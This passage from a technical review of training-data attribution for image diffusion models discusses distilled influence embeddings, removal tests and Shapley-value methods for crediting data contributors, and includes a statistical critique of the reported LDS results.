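6. Store one output for every training image. To attribute a new picture, compute its output and look up the nearest ones.

If $c$ is the cosine and $\pi$ the teacher's rank, the loss in step 5 is

$$-\pi\log p-(1-\pi)\log(1-p),\qquad p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\alpha c+\beta)}}.$$

The loss is lowest when $p=\pi$. Training also adjusts $\alpha$ and $\beta$, and $\alpha$ must be negative for a high cosine to predict high influence. With $\alpha=-10$ and $\beta=5$, for instance, a cosine of 0.9 predicts a rank of 0.02, near the top, and a cosine of 0.1 predicts 0.98. One time in ten, training uses an image from outside the 10,000 neighbours and assigns it the worst rank, so that the network learns to rank unrelated images last.

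Predicting the teacher's ranks was much easier than predicting its scores. Wang and colleagues treated the teacher's top 1,000 images as the right answers and measured how consistently the student placed them first, on a scale from 0 to 1. A student trained on ranks reached 0.724, while one trained on raw scores reached 0.009. However, ranks discard the size of the influence, so the top two images get the same ranks whether the first matters a hundred times as much as the second or only slightly more.

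Agreement with the teacher is weak evidence if the teacher is wrong, so Wang and colleagues also ran a removal test on 110 generated pictures. For each picture and method, they removed the training images the method ranked highest and retrained the model from scratch. They then measured how much the diffusion loss on the original picture rose (in thousandths) and the squared pixel difference between the original and regenerated pictures (in hundredths).

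| Method | Time per picture | Storage | Rise in loss, 500 removed | Rise in loss, 4,000 removed | Pixel change, 500 removed | Pixel change, 4,000 removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random removal | | | 3.51 | 3.47 | 4.09 | 4.05 |
| CLIP | 10 ms | 232 MB | 4.18 | 6.44 | 4.35 | 5.20 |
| CLIP with the 2023 layer | 10 ms | 232 MB | 4.35 | 6.94 | 4.55 | 5.63 |
| DINO | 12 ms | 354 MB | 4.76 | 8.06 | 4.51 | 5.88 |
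| DINO with the 2023 layer | 12 ms | 354 MB | 4.75 | 8.11 | 4.78 | 5.81 |
| DINO and CLIP text, untrained | 19 ms | 578 MB | 4.88 | 8.02 | 4.63 | 5.83 |
| Fast Data Attribution | 19 ms | 354 MB | 5.28 | 9.35 | 4.78 | 6.27 |
| D-TRAK | 47 s | 30 GB | 5.44 | 9.59 | 5.86 | 7.82 |
| The teacher | 2.3 hours | 1.9 GB | 5.83 | 10.70 | 5.64 | 7.54 |

Training the embedding on influence estimates helps, as measured by the loss. With 500 images removed, the trained embedding achieves 76% of the teacher's advantage over random removal, compared with 59% for the same features without that training. The 2023 layers add little in this test, although they considerably improved CLIP's results on the benchmark.

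The gain is much less clear in the pictures. With 500 images removed, the pixel change is 4.78 with training and 4.63 without, with standard errors of about 0.2. The gap is wider with 4,000 removed, though chance could still explain it. Removing the images D-TRAK picks changes the pictures more than removing those the trained embedding picks, and slightly more than removing the teacher's. Lin, Tao and colleagues object to using the loss as a stand-in for the picture, and their objection seems to apply here too. The student learned from a teacher that measures losses, and it improved mainly on losses.

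A lookup takes 19 milliseconds, which adds almost nothing to the 21.5 seconds the model needs to generate a picture. The preparation took much longer, since scoring the neighbours of 5,000 pictures used 1,250 GPU-hours. Running the teacher directly takes 2.3 hours per picture, so it would use less compute for anyone attributing fewer than about 550 pictures.

Shortlisting with DINO in step 2 also did little harm. When Wang and colleagues had the teacher score only the 10,000 nearest images, removing the 500 it ranked highest raised the loss by as much as when it scored the whole training set. Removing the top 4,000 raised the loss by 9.7, compared with 10.7 for the whole set. This agrees with what Lin, Tao and colleagues found when they shortlisted with CLIP.

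### The trial on Stable Diffusion

Wang and colleagues then applied the method to Stable Diffusion and LAION-400M, which took more than 17,000 GPU-hours of teacher scoring. They could not retrain a model of that size, so they measured only how well the student predicted the teacher's ranks. Training improved the predictions, which were still improving when the training data ran out.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that it is unknown whether the teacher is right at this scale. For each picture, it scored only the 100,000 images, out of 400 million, that a CLIP search had shortlisted. That shortlist held 0.025% of the training set, compared with about 8% on MS-COCO, so the reassuring result for shortlists may not carry over.

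The teacher's rankings also follow the prompt more than the picture. For a prompt that mentioned magical owls, it ranked training images full of owls highly, although the generated picture had none. Students that used only image features predicted its ranks poorly, and adding text features fixed this. The teacher may follow the prompt because it changes only the layers that connect the prompt to the image. The owl pictures may have shaped the result in ways that aren't visible, or the teacher may just be measuring similarity between captions. We can't tell which from the student's success without retraining.

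### TID and TIDE

*Distilling Diffusion Score Discrepancy for Efficient Training Data Attribution*, from September 2026, uses a different teacher. The teacher, TID, starts from the network's output instead of its loss. Add noise to a generated picture $\hat x$ and compare the outputs of the full model and a model trained without image $x_j$. TID defines the influence of $x_j$ as the squared difference between the two outputs, averaged over noise levels. It estimates this without retraining as

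$$\tau_j\approx\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(\hat g^{\top}G^{-1}g_j\big)^2\Big],$$

where $\hat g$ and $g_j$ are the gradients of the sum of the network's outputs for the two images, and $G$ is a curvature matrix. The square makes every score positive, so TID can find images that matter to a picture but can't tell whether they pushed the model towards it or away from it.

The student, TIDE, uses the diffusion model's own activations instead of a separate encoder such as CLIP or DINO. It sums the activations for a noisy image over the model's twelve blocks and condenses them into 768 numbers. The added network has 3.2 million parameters, about 3% as many as the diffusion model.

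Training works on batches of 128 training images, all with the same noise. A single forward and backward pass through the diffusion model supplies both the gradients for TID and the activations for TIDE, so there is no large collection of teacher scores to prepare in advance. For each image in the batch, the loss compares every pair of other images and penalises TIDE if it orders them differently from TID. The penalty for a pair that TID ranks at $r$ and $s$ is weighted by

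$$\left|\frac{1}{\log_2(1+r)}-\frac{1}{\log_2(1+s)}\right|.$$

Swapping the first and second images has a weight of 0.37, while swapping the 100th and 101st has a weight of about 0.0003. Fast Data Attribution's loss doesn't give extra weight to the top of the ranking, which is the part most people use.

TIDE transfers well to generated pictures, although its training data includes none. Its rankings for them have a correlation of 0.86 to 0.89 with TID's.

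The removal test used three datasets, with a new model trained for each. For each set of 20 generated pictures, the researchers removed the top 2% of training images for every picture, all at once, then retrained the model and regenerated the pictures. The table shows the probability that a picture changes more after this removal than after a random one, averaged over four measures of change, where 0.5 is chance. MUCS is a recent unlearning method.

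| Method | CIFAR-10 | ArtBench-10 | MS-COCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| DINO | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.73 |
| D-TRAK | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| DAS | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| MUCS | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.74 |
| TID | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.78 |
| TIDE | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.75 |

On CIFAR-10 and ArtBench-10, TIDE does much better than encoders that weren't trained to predict influence. Part of the gap may come from differences in how much data the test removed, since larger removals generally change the pictures more. On ArtBench-10, the test removed 30% of the training set for TIDE and 21% for CLIP, because CLIP's lists for different pictures overlap more.

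TIDE's advantage nearly disappears on MS-COCO, where it leads DINO by 0.017, less than the standard error of either figure. The order also depends on the measure of change. Removing DINO's choices had the clearer effect by CLIP similarity (0.81 against 0.75 for TIDE), while removing TIDE's had the clearer effect by structural similarity (0.74 against 0.68 for DINO). The CLIP measure may favour encoders that find images of the same subject, since removing those images is likely to change the subject of the generated image. This comparison did not include Fast Data Attribution.

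Experiments with variants of TID show which parts of a gradient score matter. On CIFAR-10, taking the gradient of the training loss instead of the output lowered the average from 0.835 to 0.757, which supports Charpiat and colleagues' old objection to loss gradients. Using separate noise for the two images, as most earlier methods do, lowered it to 0.758, and keeping the gradients' lengths instead of normalizing them lowered it to 0.783. Restoring the correction terms from the full derivation made almost no difference.

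TID has to process the training set again for each batch of queries, because the gradients are too large to store. TIDE stores only its embeddings, which occupy 0.36 GB for MS-COCO, and attributes an image in milliseconds. Preparing TIDE for MS-COCO took ten hours on one GPU.

### The search and the embedding

CLIP similarity, Fast Data Attribution and TIDE all use the same kind of lookup, which works much better in some embeddings than in others. The weak part of CLIP similarity is therefore its embedding, which was trained to match images with captions.

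Features taken from the generator don't solve the problem by themselves. In the 2023 benchmark, Wang and colleagues also tried Stable Diffusion's internal features without further training. These retrieved 28% of the object exemplars, fewer than CLIP, and about the same share of the style exemplars. TIDE also starts from a generator's activations, but it learns which parts of them predict influence.

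A similar experiment with language models used real retraining results in place of a teacher's estimates. *Enhancing Training Data Attribution with Representational Optimization* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned a small language model on 10,000 different subsets of text data and trained an embedding to predict which subsets helped with which examples. Training raised the embedding's average LDS from 7.7% to 26.2% on four datasets not used in its training, with the same 384 numbers per text. The best gradient method reached 18.5% and needed 48 times the storage. Some of the gain may come from also giving closer examples more weight when adding up the scores for a subset. The untrained embedding's results were uneven, with an LDS of 26.8% on one dataset and below 2% on the other three.

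Embeddings trained to predict influence are less convenient than CLIP similarity. TIDE works only for the model and dataset it was trained on, and computing it requires access to the model's activations. Fast Data Attribution needs access to the model to compute its teacher's scores. Outsiders can compute CLIP similarity on their own, but they can't train either of the better embeddings without help from the company that owns the model.

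## Contributors: similarity scores on three datasets

A company that shares its revenue among artists has to credit them for the model's output as a whole, and tests on single pictures don't show whether a score works for that. To test this, Lin, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Shapley Values for Attributing Global Properties of Diffusion Models*, retrained models without some of the contributors and checked whether the contributors' scores predicted the quality of the results. They published a revised version in 2025 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. The 258 painters are one of the paper's three cases.

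| | Labellers | Celebrities | Painters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset | CIFAR-20 | CelebA-HQ | ArtBench, Post-Impressionism |
| Contributors | 20 | 50 | 258 |
| Training images | 10,000 | 895 | 5,000 |
| Model | Diffusion model, 35.7 million parameters | Diffusion model, 274 million parameters | Stable Diffusion with an add-on, 5.1 million parameters |
| Quality metric | Inception Score of 10,240 pictures | Diversity of 1,024 faces | 90th percentile of the aesthetic scores of 50 paintings |

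Each labeller checked one class of photographs, and Lin and colleagues count the whole class as that labeller's contribution. The celebrities are 50 people chosen at random from the 307 with at least 15 photographs in the collection.

Lin and colleagues combined the image scores by taking their mean or maximum and checked the results against models retrained on 100 random subsets at a time. The table gives the average LDS, in percent, for subsets with half of the contributors.

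| Similarity score | Labellers | Celebrities | Painters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel, mean | −11.8 | −8.9 | 11.2 |
| Pixel, maximum | −31.8 | 21.7 | 14.6 |
| CLIP, mean | 5.8 or −21.3 | −32.2 | −7.0 |
| CLIP, maximum | 11.3 | −0.9 | −1.8 |
| Gradient, mean | 5.8 | −18.3 | 0.3 |
| Gradient, maximum | −0.9 | −12.9 | 10.5 |

None of the six scores has a positive LDS in all three cases. The best score for the celebrities, the pixel maximum, is the worst one for the labellers. (With only 20 labellers, even random scores can land well away from zero, so the smaller figures in the first column mean little.)

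CLIP's mean has two entries for the labellers because the paper gives two different values. In the main table, its LDS is 5.79 ± 3.67, identical to the gradient mean's. An appendix table repeats that figure for the gradient mean but gives −21.27 ± 1.37 for CLIP's. The main table's figure for CLIP is probably a copying error. If so, CLIP's mean has a negative LDS in all three cases.

### Why a close match can predict lower quality

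An LDS of −32% means that CLIP's mean puts two random halves of the celebrities in the right order only about 39% of the time. A plausible reason is that the full model mostly generates common types of face. The celebrities closest to its output on average would then also have common types of face, and adding more of them would make the output less diverse. This fits Lin and colleagues' finding that the celebrities with the highest estimated Shapley values tended to come from outside the majority clusters of faces.

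For the painters, a much simpler score did better than any of the similarity scores. Lin and colleagues averaged the aesthetic scores of each artist's training images, without using the generated pictures, and got an LDS of 24.9%. The aesthetic score is a linear function of an image's CLIP embedding, so CLIP embeddings contain information about which artists raise the metric. Taking the cosine with the generated pictures loses that information, because a painting can be close to the model's typical output whether that output is attractive or dull.

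The aggregation rule also affects the LDS, but not always in the same direction. Switching from the mean to the maximum raises the LDS of pixel similarity by 31 points for the celebrities and lowers it by 20 points for the labellers.

The LDS also depends on the share of contributors who remain in the test subsets. For the painters, the gradient maximum has an LDS of 22.1% when a quarter of them remain, 10.5% with half and 1.3% with three quarters. For the labellers, the LDS of CLIP's maximum rises from −1.2% with a quarter to 16.1% with three quarters. The three-quarters test is the closest to a few artists withdrawing from a large collection, and in that test no similarity score for the painters has an LDS above 3.4%.

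The gradient scores for the celebrities differ greatly between the two versions of the paper. In the first version, the gradient mean looked like one of the best methods. Its LDS was 25.9%, almost the same as the Shapley estimate's 26.3%, and it beat that estimate on the smaller and larger subsets. In the published version, its LDS is −18.3%, which is worse than guessing. The figures for pixel similarity, CLIP similarity and the Shapley estimate are the same in both versions, so presumably the gradient calculation changed and the retrained models didn't.

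### Shapley values from a pruned model

Lin and colleagues' own method estimates each contributor's Shapley value. It still trains a model for every sampled subset, but it makes the training much shorter:

1. Take the full model and prune it, which means deleting the parameters with the smallest values. This leaves 19.8 million of 35.7 million parameters for the photographs, 70.9 million of 274 million for the faces and 2.6 million of 5.1 million for the paintings.
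2. Train the pruned model briefly on all the data, to restore its quality.
3. Draw a random subset of contributors and continue training the pruned model on their images only, for 1,000 steps (photographs), 500 (faces) or 200 (paintings).
4. Generate pictures and compute the quality metric.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for several hundred subsets, then fit one score per contributor so that the scores of a subset's members add up to its measured result as closely as possible.

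If $F_0$ is the metric for an untrained model and $F(S_j)$ the result for subset $S_j$, the fit in step 5 minimizes

$$\frac1M\sum_{j=1}^{M}\Big(F_0+\sum_{i\in S_j}\beta_i-F(S_j)\Big)^2,$$

subject to the condition that all the scores $\beta_i$ add up to the full model's result minus $F_0$. The subsets in step 3 have to come from a particular distribution, which favours very small and very large groups. With 20 contributors, a group of 1 comes up about five times as often as a group of 10, and so does a group of 19. Given enough subsets drawn this way, the fitted scores approach the Shapley values.

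One subset takes 10 to 23 minutes, which is 5 to 19 times faster than retraining. The whole calculation takes less than a day on eight GPUs, while full retraining would take 4 to 17 days.

Step 3 is the weak point, because the pruned model has already learned from the removed contributors, and a few hundred training steps may not undo that. The study's project page, *contributor attribution* (Lu, Lin and colleagues, 2025), gives a theoretical upper limit on the resulting error. This limit grows with the square root of the number of contributors and stays above zero however long the extra training lasts, so the evidence for the shortcut has to come from experiments. For the photographs, Lin and colleagues compared the shortcut's pictures with those from properly retrained models. The FID between the two was 25.5, compared with 43.1 for the shortcut without pruning.

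The next table gives the LDS of the methods that don't rely on similarity. Renormalised influence is an influence function divided by the length of the training image's gradient. Journey-TRAK applies TRAK to the noisy intermediate stages of a generated image as well as the finished one.

| Method | Labellers | Celebrities | Painters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renormalised influence | 11.4 | 10.2 | −11.4 |
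| TRAK | 7.9 | 3.2 | −8.2 |
| Journey-TRAK | −42.9 | −2.9 | −11.4 |
| D-TRAK | 10.9 | −27.2 | 11.3 |
| Leave-one-out, by retraining | 30.7 | −1.2 | 3.7 |
| Shapley, by pruned fine-tuning | 61.5 | 26.3 | 61.4 or 51.6 |
| Shapley, by retraining | 70.6 | 28.6 | 52.3 |

The Shapley estimates are the only ones with a positive LDS in all three cases. For the painters, the main table lists 61.4% for the pruned model, but two appendix tables list 61.4% for fine-tuning without pruning and 51.6% for the pruned model. The lower figure is still about twice that of the best alternative.

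Lin and colleagues say their approach also beats the others on smaller and larger subsets, but this isn't quite true for the celebrities. With a quarter of them in each subset, leave-one-out reaches 11.9% and the Shapley estimate 10.1%. With three quarters, the pixel maximum reaches 24.8% and the Shapley estimate 24.1%. These differences are within the margins of error, so it is fair to call both results ties. Even full retraining reaches only about 30% for the celebrities, so either their effects on diversity don't add up well or the measurements are very noisy.

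The comparison favours the Shapley method in two ways. The method measures the quality metric on hundreds of models, while a similarity score uses no information about the metric. Step 5 also fits scores so that their sums predict the results for subsets, which is almost exactly what the LDS measures on other subsets. The method's advantage disappears with fewer subsets. With 100 instead of 500, the pruned estimate for the labellers has an LDS of −5.4%, which is worse than CLIP's maximum.

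### TRAK and leave-one-out are unstable too

TRAK and D-TRAK clearly beat the similarity scores on single pictures, but not for contributors. For the celebrities, D-TRAK does nearly as badly as CLIP's mean. Lin and colleagues conclude that adding up scores based on the diffusion loss is not enough to credit contributors for a global metric. That seems right. Curvature corrects the estimate of an image's effect on the loss, but an image can strongly affect how well the model predicts noise without making its output more diverse or more attractive.

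Leave-one-out measures the right quantity but still performs poorly on two of the three datasets. Lin and colleagues link the poor results to the larger number of contributors, which makes the effect of removing any one of them harder to detect.

Leave-one-out also depends heavily on the removal method. Its LDS for the labellers is 30.7% with full retraining and 27.4% with pruned fine-tuning, but −66.1% with ordinary fine-tuning. Lin and colleagues also tried the Banzhaf value, which resembles the Shapley value but gives every combination of contributors equal weight. With full retraining, its LDS was 37.1% for the labellers, 6.8% for the celebrities and 16.2% for the painters, well below the Shapley value's LDS on all three datasets.

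### Removing and keeping the top contributors

For the removal test, Lin and colleagues removed the top 40% of contributors in each ranking and retrained. They also trained models on only the top 60%, leaving out the bottom 40%. The table shows the percentage change in the quality metric, where higher is better in all three cases.

| Case | Ranking by | Top 40% removed | Only top 60% kept |
|---|---|---|---|
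| Labellers | CLIP, maximum | −15.0 | −9.5 |
| Labellers | Leave-one-out | −17.3 | +9.5 |
| Labellers | Shapley estimate | −23.2 | +17.0 |
| Celebrities | Pixel similarity | −6.6 | +8.9 |
| Celebrities | Renormalised influence | +0.2 | +6.0 |
| Celebrities | Shapley estimate | −7.8 | +20.0 |
| Painters | Pixel, maximum | −0.05 | |
| Painters | D-TRAK | +0.6 | |
| Painters | Artist's mean aesthetic score | −1.3 | |
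| Painters | Shapley estimate | −1.9 | |

For the labellers, CLIP's ranking barely separates helpful classes from harmful ones. Removing the eight classes that CLIP ranked highest, out of 20, lowered the Inception Score, but removing almost any eight might do so because the score is higher for pictures that cover many classes. Removing the eight that CLIP ranked lowest reduced the score by a similar amount, leaving a model trained on the other 12 classes 9.45% below the full model. Training on the 12 classes that the Shapley estimate ranked highest raised the score by 17%.

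An appendix example gives the same impression. Removing the top 10%, 20% and 40% of classes by the Shapley estimate gave Inception Scores of 6.13, 5.60 and 5.35. With CLIP's ranking, the scores were 6.26, 6.55 and 6.37, so removing more of the supposedly important classes made the output slightly better. (At 40%, the gap between the two methods is wider here than in the main results, so the two sets of figures probably come from different training runs.)

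The Shapley ranking puts classes such as motorcycles, buses and lawnmowers at the top. Lin and colleagues interpret this as a sign of good labelling, and the Inception Score classifier's predictions are more confident for training photographs in the top fifth of classes than for the rest. But buses may just be easier to recognise than leopards, however carefully both are labelled. Payments based on these values would partly reward contributors for the class they were assigned.

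Similarity scores do best on the celebrity dataset. Removing the top 40% by pixel similarity lowered diversity by 6.6%, close to the 7.8% for the Shapley estimate, and the pixel ranking takes almost no computation. It was less good at finding the people whose photographs reduced diversity, since keeping its top 60% raised diversity less than half as much as keeping the Shapley estimate's top 60%. But Lin and colleagues chose the best method in each category by its LDS, which they could calculate only after retraining hundreds of models. Someone without those models would have no particular reason to prefer the pixel maximum, the best of the six similarity scores, over CLIP's mean, the worst.

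For the painters, every change is tiny. The 90th-percentile aesthetic score is a little over 7, so a 1.9% fall after removing roughly 100 artists is about 0.14 points. With 50 pictures, that percentile depends on the few scores around the fifth best. If single pictures' scores have a standard deviation of 0.4, chance alone would typically move it by about 0.1. The order of the four methods matches the order of their LDS, but changes this small are weak evidence of a difference between pixel similarity and D-TRAK.

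### What the reversals can't tell us

The study can't establish whether the quality metric causes the reversals, because the dataset, the model and the metric all change together from one case to the next. The number of contributors also changes, as does the number of images each one supplies: 500 per labeller, but fewer than 20 for the average celebrity or painter. The metric is still a plausible cause, because similarity to typical output should matter differently for diversity than for beauty.

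The pixel similarity score also differs between datasets, comparing actual pixels for the labellers but compressed encodings from a pretrained network for the celebrities and painters. The jump in the pixel maximum from −31.8% to 21.7% might therefore come from the metric, the faces, the smaller collections or the encoding, and we can't separate these with one metric per dataset. In *SurrogateSHAP*, Lu and colleagues measure several metrics on the same dataset, which removes most of these differences.

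## Contributors: the same scores under different quality metrics

Lu and colleagues tested the similarity scores again on the labellers and the painters, and added a set of fashion brands. They used two quality metrics each for the labellers and the brands.

| | Labellers | Painters | Brands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contributors | 20 | 258 | 100 |
| Training images | 10,000 | 5,000 | 4,468 |
| Model | Diffusion model, 10.4 million parameters, trained from scratch | Stable Diffusion, fine-tuned in full | FLUX.1-dev with an add-on, 358 million parameters |
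| Quality metrics | Inception Score and FID of 10,240 pictures | Mean aesthetic score of 150 paintings | Diversity and LPIPS |

FLUX.1-dev is a public text-to-image model with 12 billion parameters. The brand images are product photographs without faces, from the 100 brands with the most products. Each prompt names the brand or, for paintings, the artist.

Lu and colleagues' own method, SurrogateSHAP, estimates Shapley values without retraining. For each sampled subset of contributors, it generates pictures with the full model, using only those contributors' prompts, and computes the quality metric on the pictures. After 600 to 800 subsets, it fits gradient-boosted trees (small decision trees that each correct the errors of the earlier ones) to the results and calculates the Shapley values from the trees. Lu and colleagues retrain models only for the test, on 100 random subsets with a quarter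 of the contributors, 100 with half and 100 with three quarters.

The table gives the average LDS, in percent, for subsets with half of the contributors.

| Method | Labellers: Inception Score | Labellers: FID | Painters: aesthetic score | Brands: diversity | Brands: LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel, mean | −8.9 | 13.7 | −5.4 | 10.2 | −14.9 |
| Pixel, maximum | −23.2 | 8.4 | 5.4 | −21.4 | 22.3 |
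| CLIP, mean | −21.5 | 20.1 | 5.6 | 14.8 | −4.2 |
| CLIP, maximum | 20.4 | −17.8 | 3.6 | 1.9 | 9.0 |
| Gradient, mean | 13.3 | −11.5 | 5.7 | 19.4 | −23.2 |
| Gradient, maximum | −20.7 | 12.5 | 5.7 | 18.5 | −23.2 |
| GMValuator | 27.9 | 5.4 | 3.5 | −2.9 | −12.8 |
| TRAK | 24.1 | 12.8 | −5.3 | 6.3 | 18.5 |
| Leave-one-out | 48.3 | 34.8 | −0.2 | −3.9 | −1.5 |
| Shapley, by pruned fine-tuning | 40.0 | −14.1 | 18.9 | 20.3 | 18.6 |
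| SurrogateSHAP | 79.7 | 51.2 | 39.0 | 32.4 | 42.6 |

SurrogateSHAP comes first on every metric here. (The paper's text gives 44.1% for the painters, but its table has 39.0%.) Lu and colleagues write that SurrogateSHAP also wins consistently on smaller and larger subsets, and it does in eight of the ten remaining columns. The exceptions are FID with three quarters of the labellers, where leave-one-out reaches 34.3% and SurrogateSHAP 23.6%, and LPIPS with a quarter of the brands, where pruned fine-tuning is slightly ahead.

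The similarity scores change sign from column to column, and there are several possible reasons. Some of them say little about the scores themselves.

### Higher is better for Inception Score, lower for FID

For all six pixel, CLIP and gradient scores, the LDS has opposite signs on Inception Score and FID. These results are consistent, because a better model has a higher Inception Score and a lower FID. A similarity score doesn't depend on the metric, so each subset's sum is the same in both columns. CLIP's mean has a negative LDS on Inception Score and a positive one on FID, as we would expect if it favours classes that make the model worse.

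This explanation works only if the LDS uses raw FID, without flipping its sign to make higher values better. The paper's formula for the LDS has no sign change. Lu and colleagues' code includes an example command for FID with two reference values, 250.0 and 20.2. These appear to be the FID with no contributors and with all of them, which also suggests that the LDS uses raw FID.

Their removal test is a further check, though they don't use it as one. With raw FID, leave-one-out gives the most useful class the lowest value, because removing that class raises FID most. Removing the class that leave-one-out ranked first raised FID by 18%, and removing the class ranked last raised it by 23%. Removing the top eight classes raised FID by 30%, and removing the bottom eight raised it by 83%. The useful classes are therefore at the bottom, as expected if the values came from raw FID. Leave-one-out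 also has a positive LDS on FID, so the LDS very probably uses raw FID too.

If so, the published removal test reads the leave-one-out ranking upside down. It treats a larger rise in FID after removing the top classes as a success, and compares leave-one-out's 30% with 59% for SurrogateSHAP. The fair figure for leave-one-out would be 83%. Turned the right way up, its ranking does better than SurrogateSHAP's when six or eight classes go, and worse when only one or two go. (Removing any single class in these tests raised FID by 12% to 28%, so comparing two removals is safer than comparing either with the full model.)

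A higher Inception Score and a lower FID both indicate better quality, so the two metrics agree when a score's figures for them have opposite signs. On both metrics, mean CLIP similarity predicts lower quality and maximum CLIP similarity predicts higher quality. Across the three subset sizes, the six scores have opposite signs in 14 of 18 cases. In three of the four exceptions, at least one of the two figures is within two points of zero.

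The pattern is even clearer for the brands, where diversity and LPIPS have opposite signs in 17 of 18 cases. Higher diversity and lower LPIPS are both improvements, so a score that predicts one generally predicts the other. Sign reversals between these pairs of metrics are therefore poor evidence that similarity scores are erratic.

GMValuator and TRAK have a positive LDS on both Inception Score and FID, which the direction of the metric doesn't explain. With raw FID, where lower is better, the classes they favour go with better models by Inception Score and worse models by FID. With three quarters of the labellers, GMValuator's LDS on FID is 30.1%, higher than SurrogateSHAP's, but a company that kept the classes GMValuator ranked highest would tend to get a worse FID. Leave-one-out and the Shapley methods don't have this problem because they compute their values from the metric, so the sign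 of each value shows which way a class moves it.

### Aggregation rules and subset sizes

The metric's direction also can't explain why CLIP's mean and maximum disagree. On Inception Score, switching from the mean to the maximum changes CLIP's LDS from −21.5% to 20.4% and gradient similarity's from 13.3% to −20.7%. Collection size isn't the reason either, since all the classes are equally large.

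The share of labellers in the test subsets matters as well.

| Method | Inception Score: quarter | Half | Three quarters | FID: quarter | Half | Three quarters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel, mean | −4.8 | −8.9 | −5.8 | 0.8 | 13.7 | −1.8 |
| Pixel, maximum | −20.3 | −23.2 | −12.1 | −1.3 | 8.4 | −9.9 |
| CLIP, mean | 18.7 | −21.5 | −18.8 | −5.2 | 20.1 | 20.0 |
| CLIP, maximum | −8.1 | 20.4 | 16.8 | 1.4 | −17.8 | −7.4 |
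| Gradient, mean | 18.7 | 13.3 | 29.4 | −38.5 | −11.5 | −17.2 |
| Gradient, maximum | 7.0 | −20.7 | −1.0 | −6.2 | 12.5 | −2.4 |
| GMValuator | 30.4 | 27.9 | −5.9 | −15.3 | 5.4 | 30.1 |
| Leave-one-out | 68.5 | 48.3 | 50.9 | −13.4 | 34.8 | 34.3 |

A higher mean CLIP score predicts a higher Inception Score when the subsets contain five classes and a lower one when they contain ten. Each class has the same CLIP score in both cases, but its value could differ, because a class that helps a model trained on only four others may add little to a model that already has nine.

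A clerical error could also produce this reversal. If the labels for CLIP's mean and maximum were swapped in the table for a quarter of the labellers, correcting them would give the mean −8.1%, −21.5% and −18.8% on Inception Score, and the maximum 18.7%, 20.4% and 16.8%. The FID figures would become consistent too. However, Lin and colleagues also found a slightly negative LDS for CLIP's maximum with a quarter of the labellers, which is some evidence against a swap. A swap also wouldn't explain the other rows. GMValuator's LDS on Inception Score falls from 30.4% to −5.9% as the subsets grow, and leave-one-out's on FID rises from −13.4% to 34.8%.

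Leave-one-out unsurprisingly predicts FID better when most of the classes are present. The quarter column is more relevant than the three-quarters column to a company that wants to build a much smaller training set, and the similarity score that does best in one column may be among the worst in the other.

### How far a random ranking can get

A short calculation, which Lu and colleagues don't give, shows how large an LDS a ranking unrelated to the metric can get by chance.

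Suppose the metric is additive, so that each contributor $i$ adds a fixed amount $\beta_i$, and an attribution method gives that contributor the score $\tau_i$. Draw random subsets $S$ of $k$ out of $n$ contributors. The covariance between the predicted sum and the true sum is

$$\mathrm{Cov}\Big(\sum_{i\in S}\tau_i,\ \sum_{i\in S}\beta_i\Big)=\frac{k(n-k)}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(\tau_i-\bar\tau)(\beta_i-\bar\beta).$$

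The variances of the two sums share a factor that cancels in the correlation, leaving the ordinary correlation between scores and true values across the $n$ contributors. This doesn't depend on subset size, so with an additive metric the columns for a quarter, half and three quarters should roughly agree.

The LDS uses rank correlation, which is slightly lower than the Pearson correlation $\rho$. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, convert $\rho$ to rank correlation with $\rho_{\text{rank}}=\frac{6}{\pi}\arcsin(\rho/2)$, which holds when the predicted and measured results are jointly normal. Under that assumption, the two differ by at most about two percentage points.

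Shuffling the scores at random among $n$ contributors gives a correlation with the true values that averages zero, with a standard deviation of exactly $1/\sqrt{n-1}$. That is 23% for 20 labellers, 10% for 100 brands and 6% for 258 painters. Even testing all 184,756 ways to choose ten of the 20 classes would not reduce the 23%, because the uncertainty comes from having only 20 classes to rank.

The next table compares this spread with the LDS of the six scores based on pixels, CLIP and gradients. The typical size is the root mean square of these six LDS values, so their signs have no effect.

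| Metric | Contributors | Spread of a random ranking | Typical size for the six similarity scores | SurrogateSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception Score | 20 | 23% | 19% | 79.7% |
| FID | 20 | 23% | 15% | 51.2% |
| Aesthetic score | 258 | 6% | 5% | 39.0% |
| Diversity | 100 | 10% | 16% | 32.4% |
| LPIPS | 100 | 10% | 18% | 42.6% |

For the labellers and the painters, the similarity scores do about as well as random numbers. The CLIP mean of −21.5% could be due to chance with only 20 labellers, so it is weak evidence that CLIP similarity tends to favour harmful classes. SurrogateSHAP's 79.7% is about three and a half times the spread expected by chance, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

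The published confidence intervals don't cover this uncertainty. Lu and colleagues give −17.8% ± 1.0 for CLIP's maximum on FID, but that interval describes five repetitions with the same 20 classes. A random ranking could also get about −18% in all five. The interval does support the narrower conclusion that CLIP's maximum puts subsets of these classes in the wrong order for raw FID, and so favours the better models.

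The intervals may also leave out variation from the choice of subsets. With 100 subsets, an LDS near zero has a standard error of about 10 points, so averaging over five freshly drawn sets of subsets should give a 95% interval of at least ±9. Some intervals for the labellers are as narrow as ±0.2, which suggests that the five repetitions used the same subsets.

On Inception Score, the signs of all six similarity scores match those Lin and colleagues found a year earlier, if one uses the appendix figure for CLIP's mean. This suggests that the results aren't artefacts of one model or one set of training runs. But both studies used the same 20 classes, so someone would have to repeat the test on many different groups of classes to find out how similarity scores behave in general.

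Chance errors affect tests on single pictures much less. *Learning to Weight Parameters for Training Data Attribution*, for example, averages the LDS over 500 generated images, so chance errors in the individual rankings largely cancel out. Here, each metric gives a single number for the whole model, so this averaging isn't possible.

The brands may be an exception, since their scores are typically modestly larger than chance alone would produce. If all five repetitions used the same 100 subsets, however, the choice of subsets would raise the expected spread from 10% to about 14%. The six scores are also related, as are the two metrics, so the 12 figures for the brands amount to far fewer independent results.

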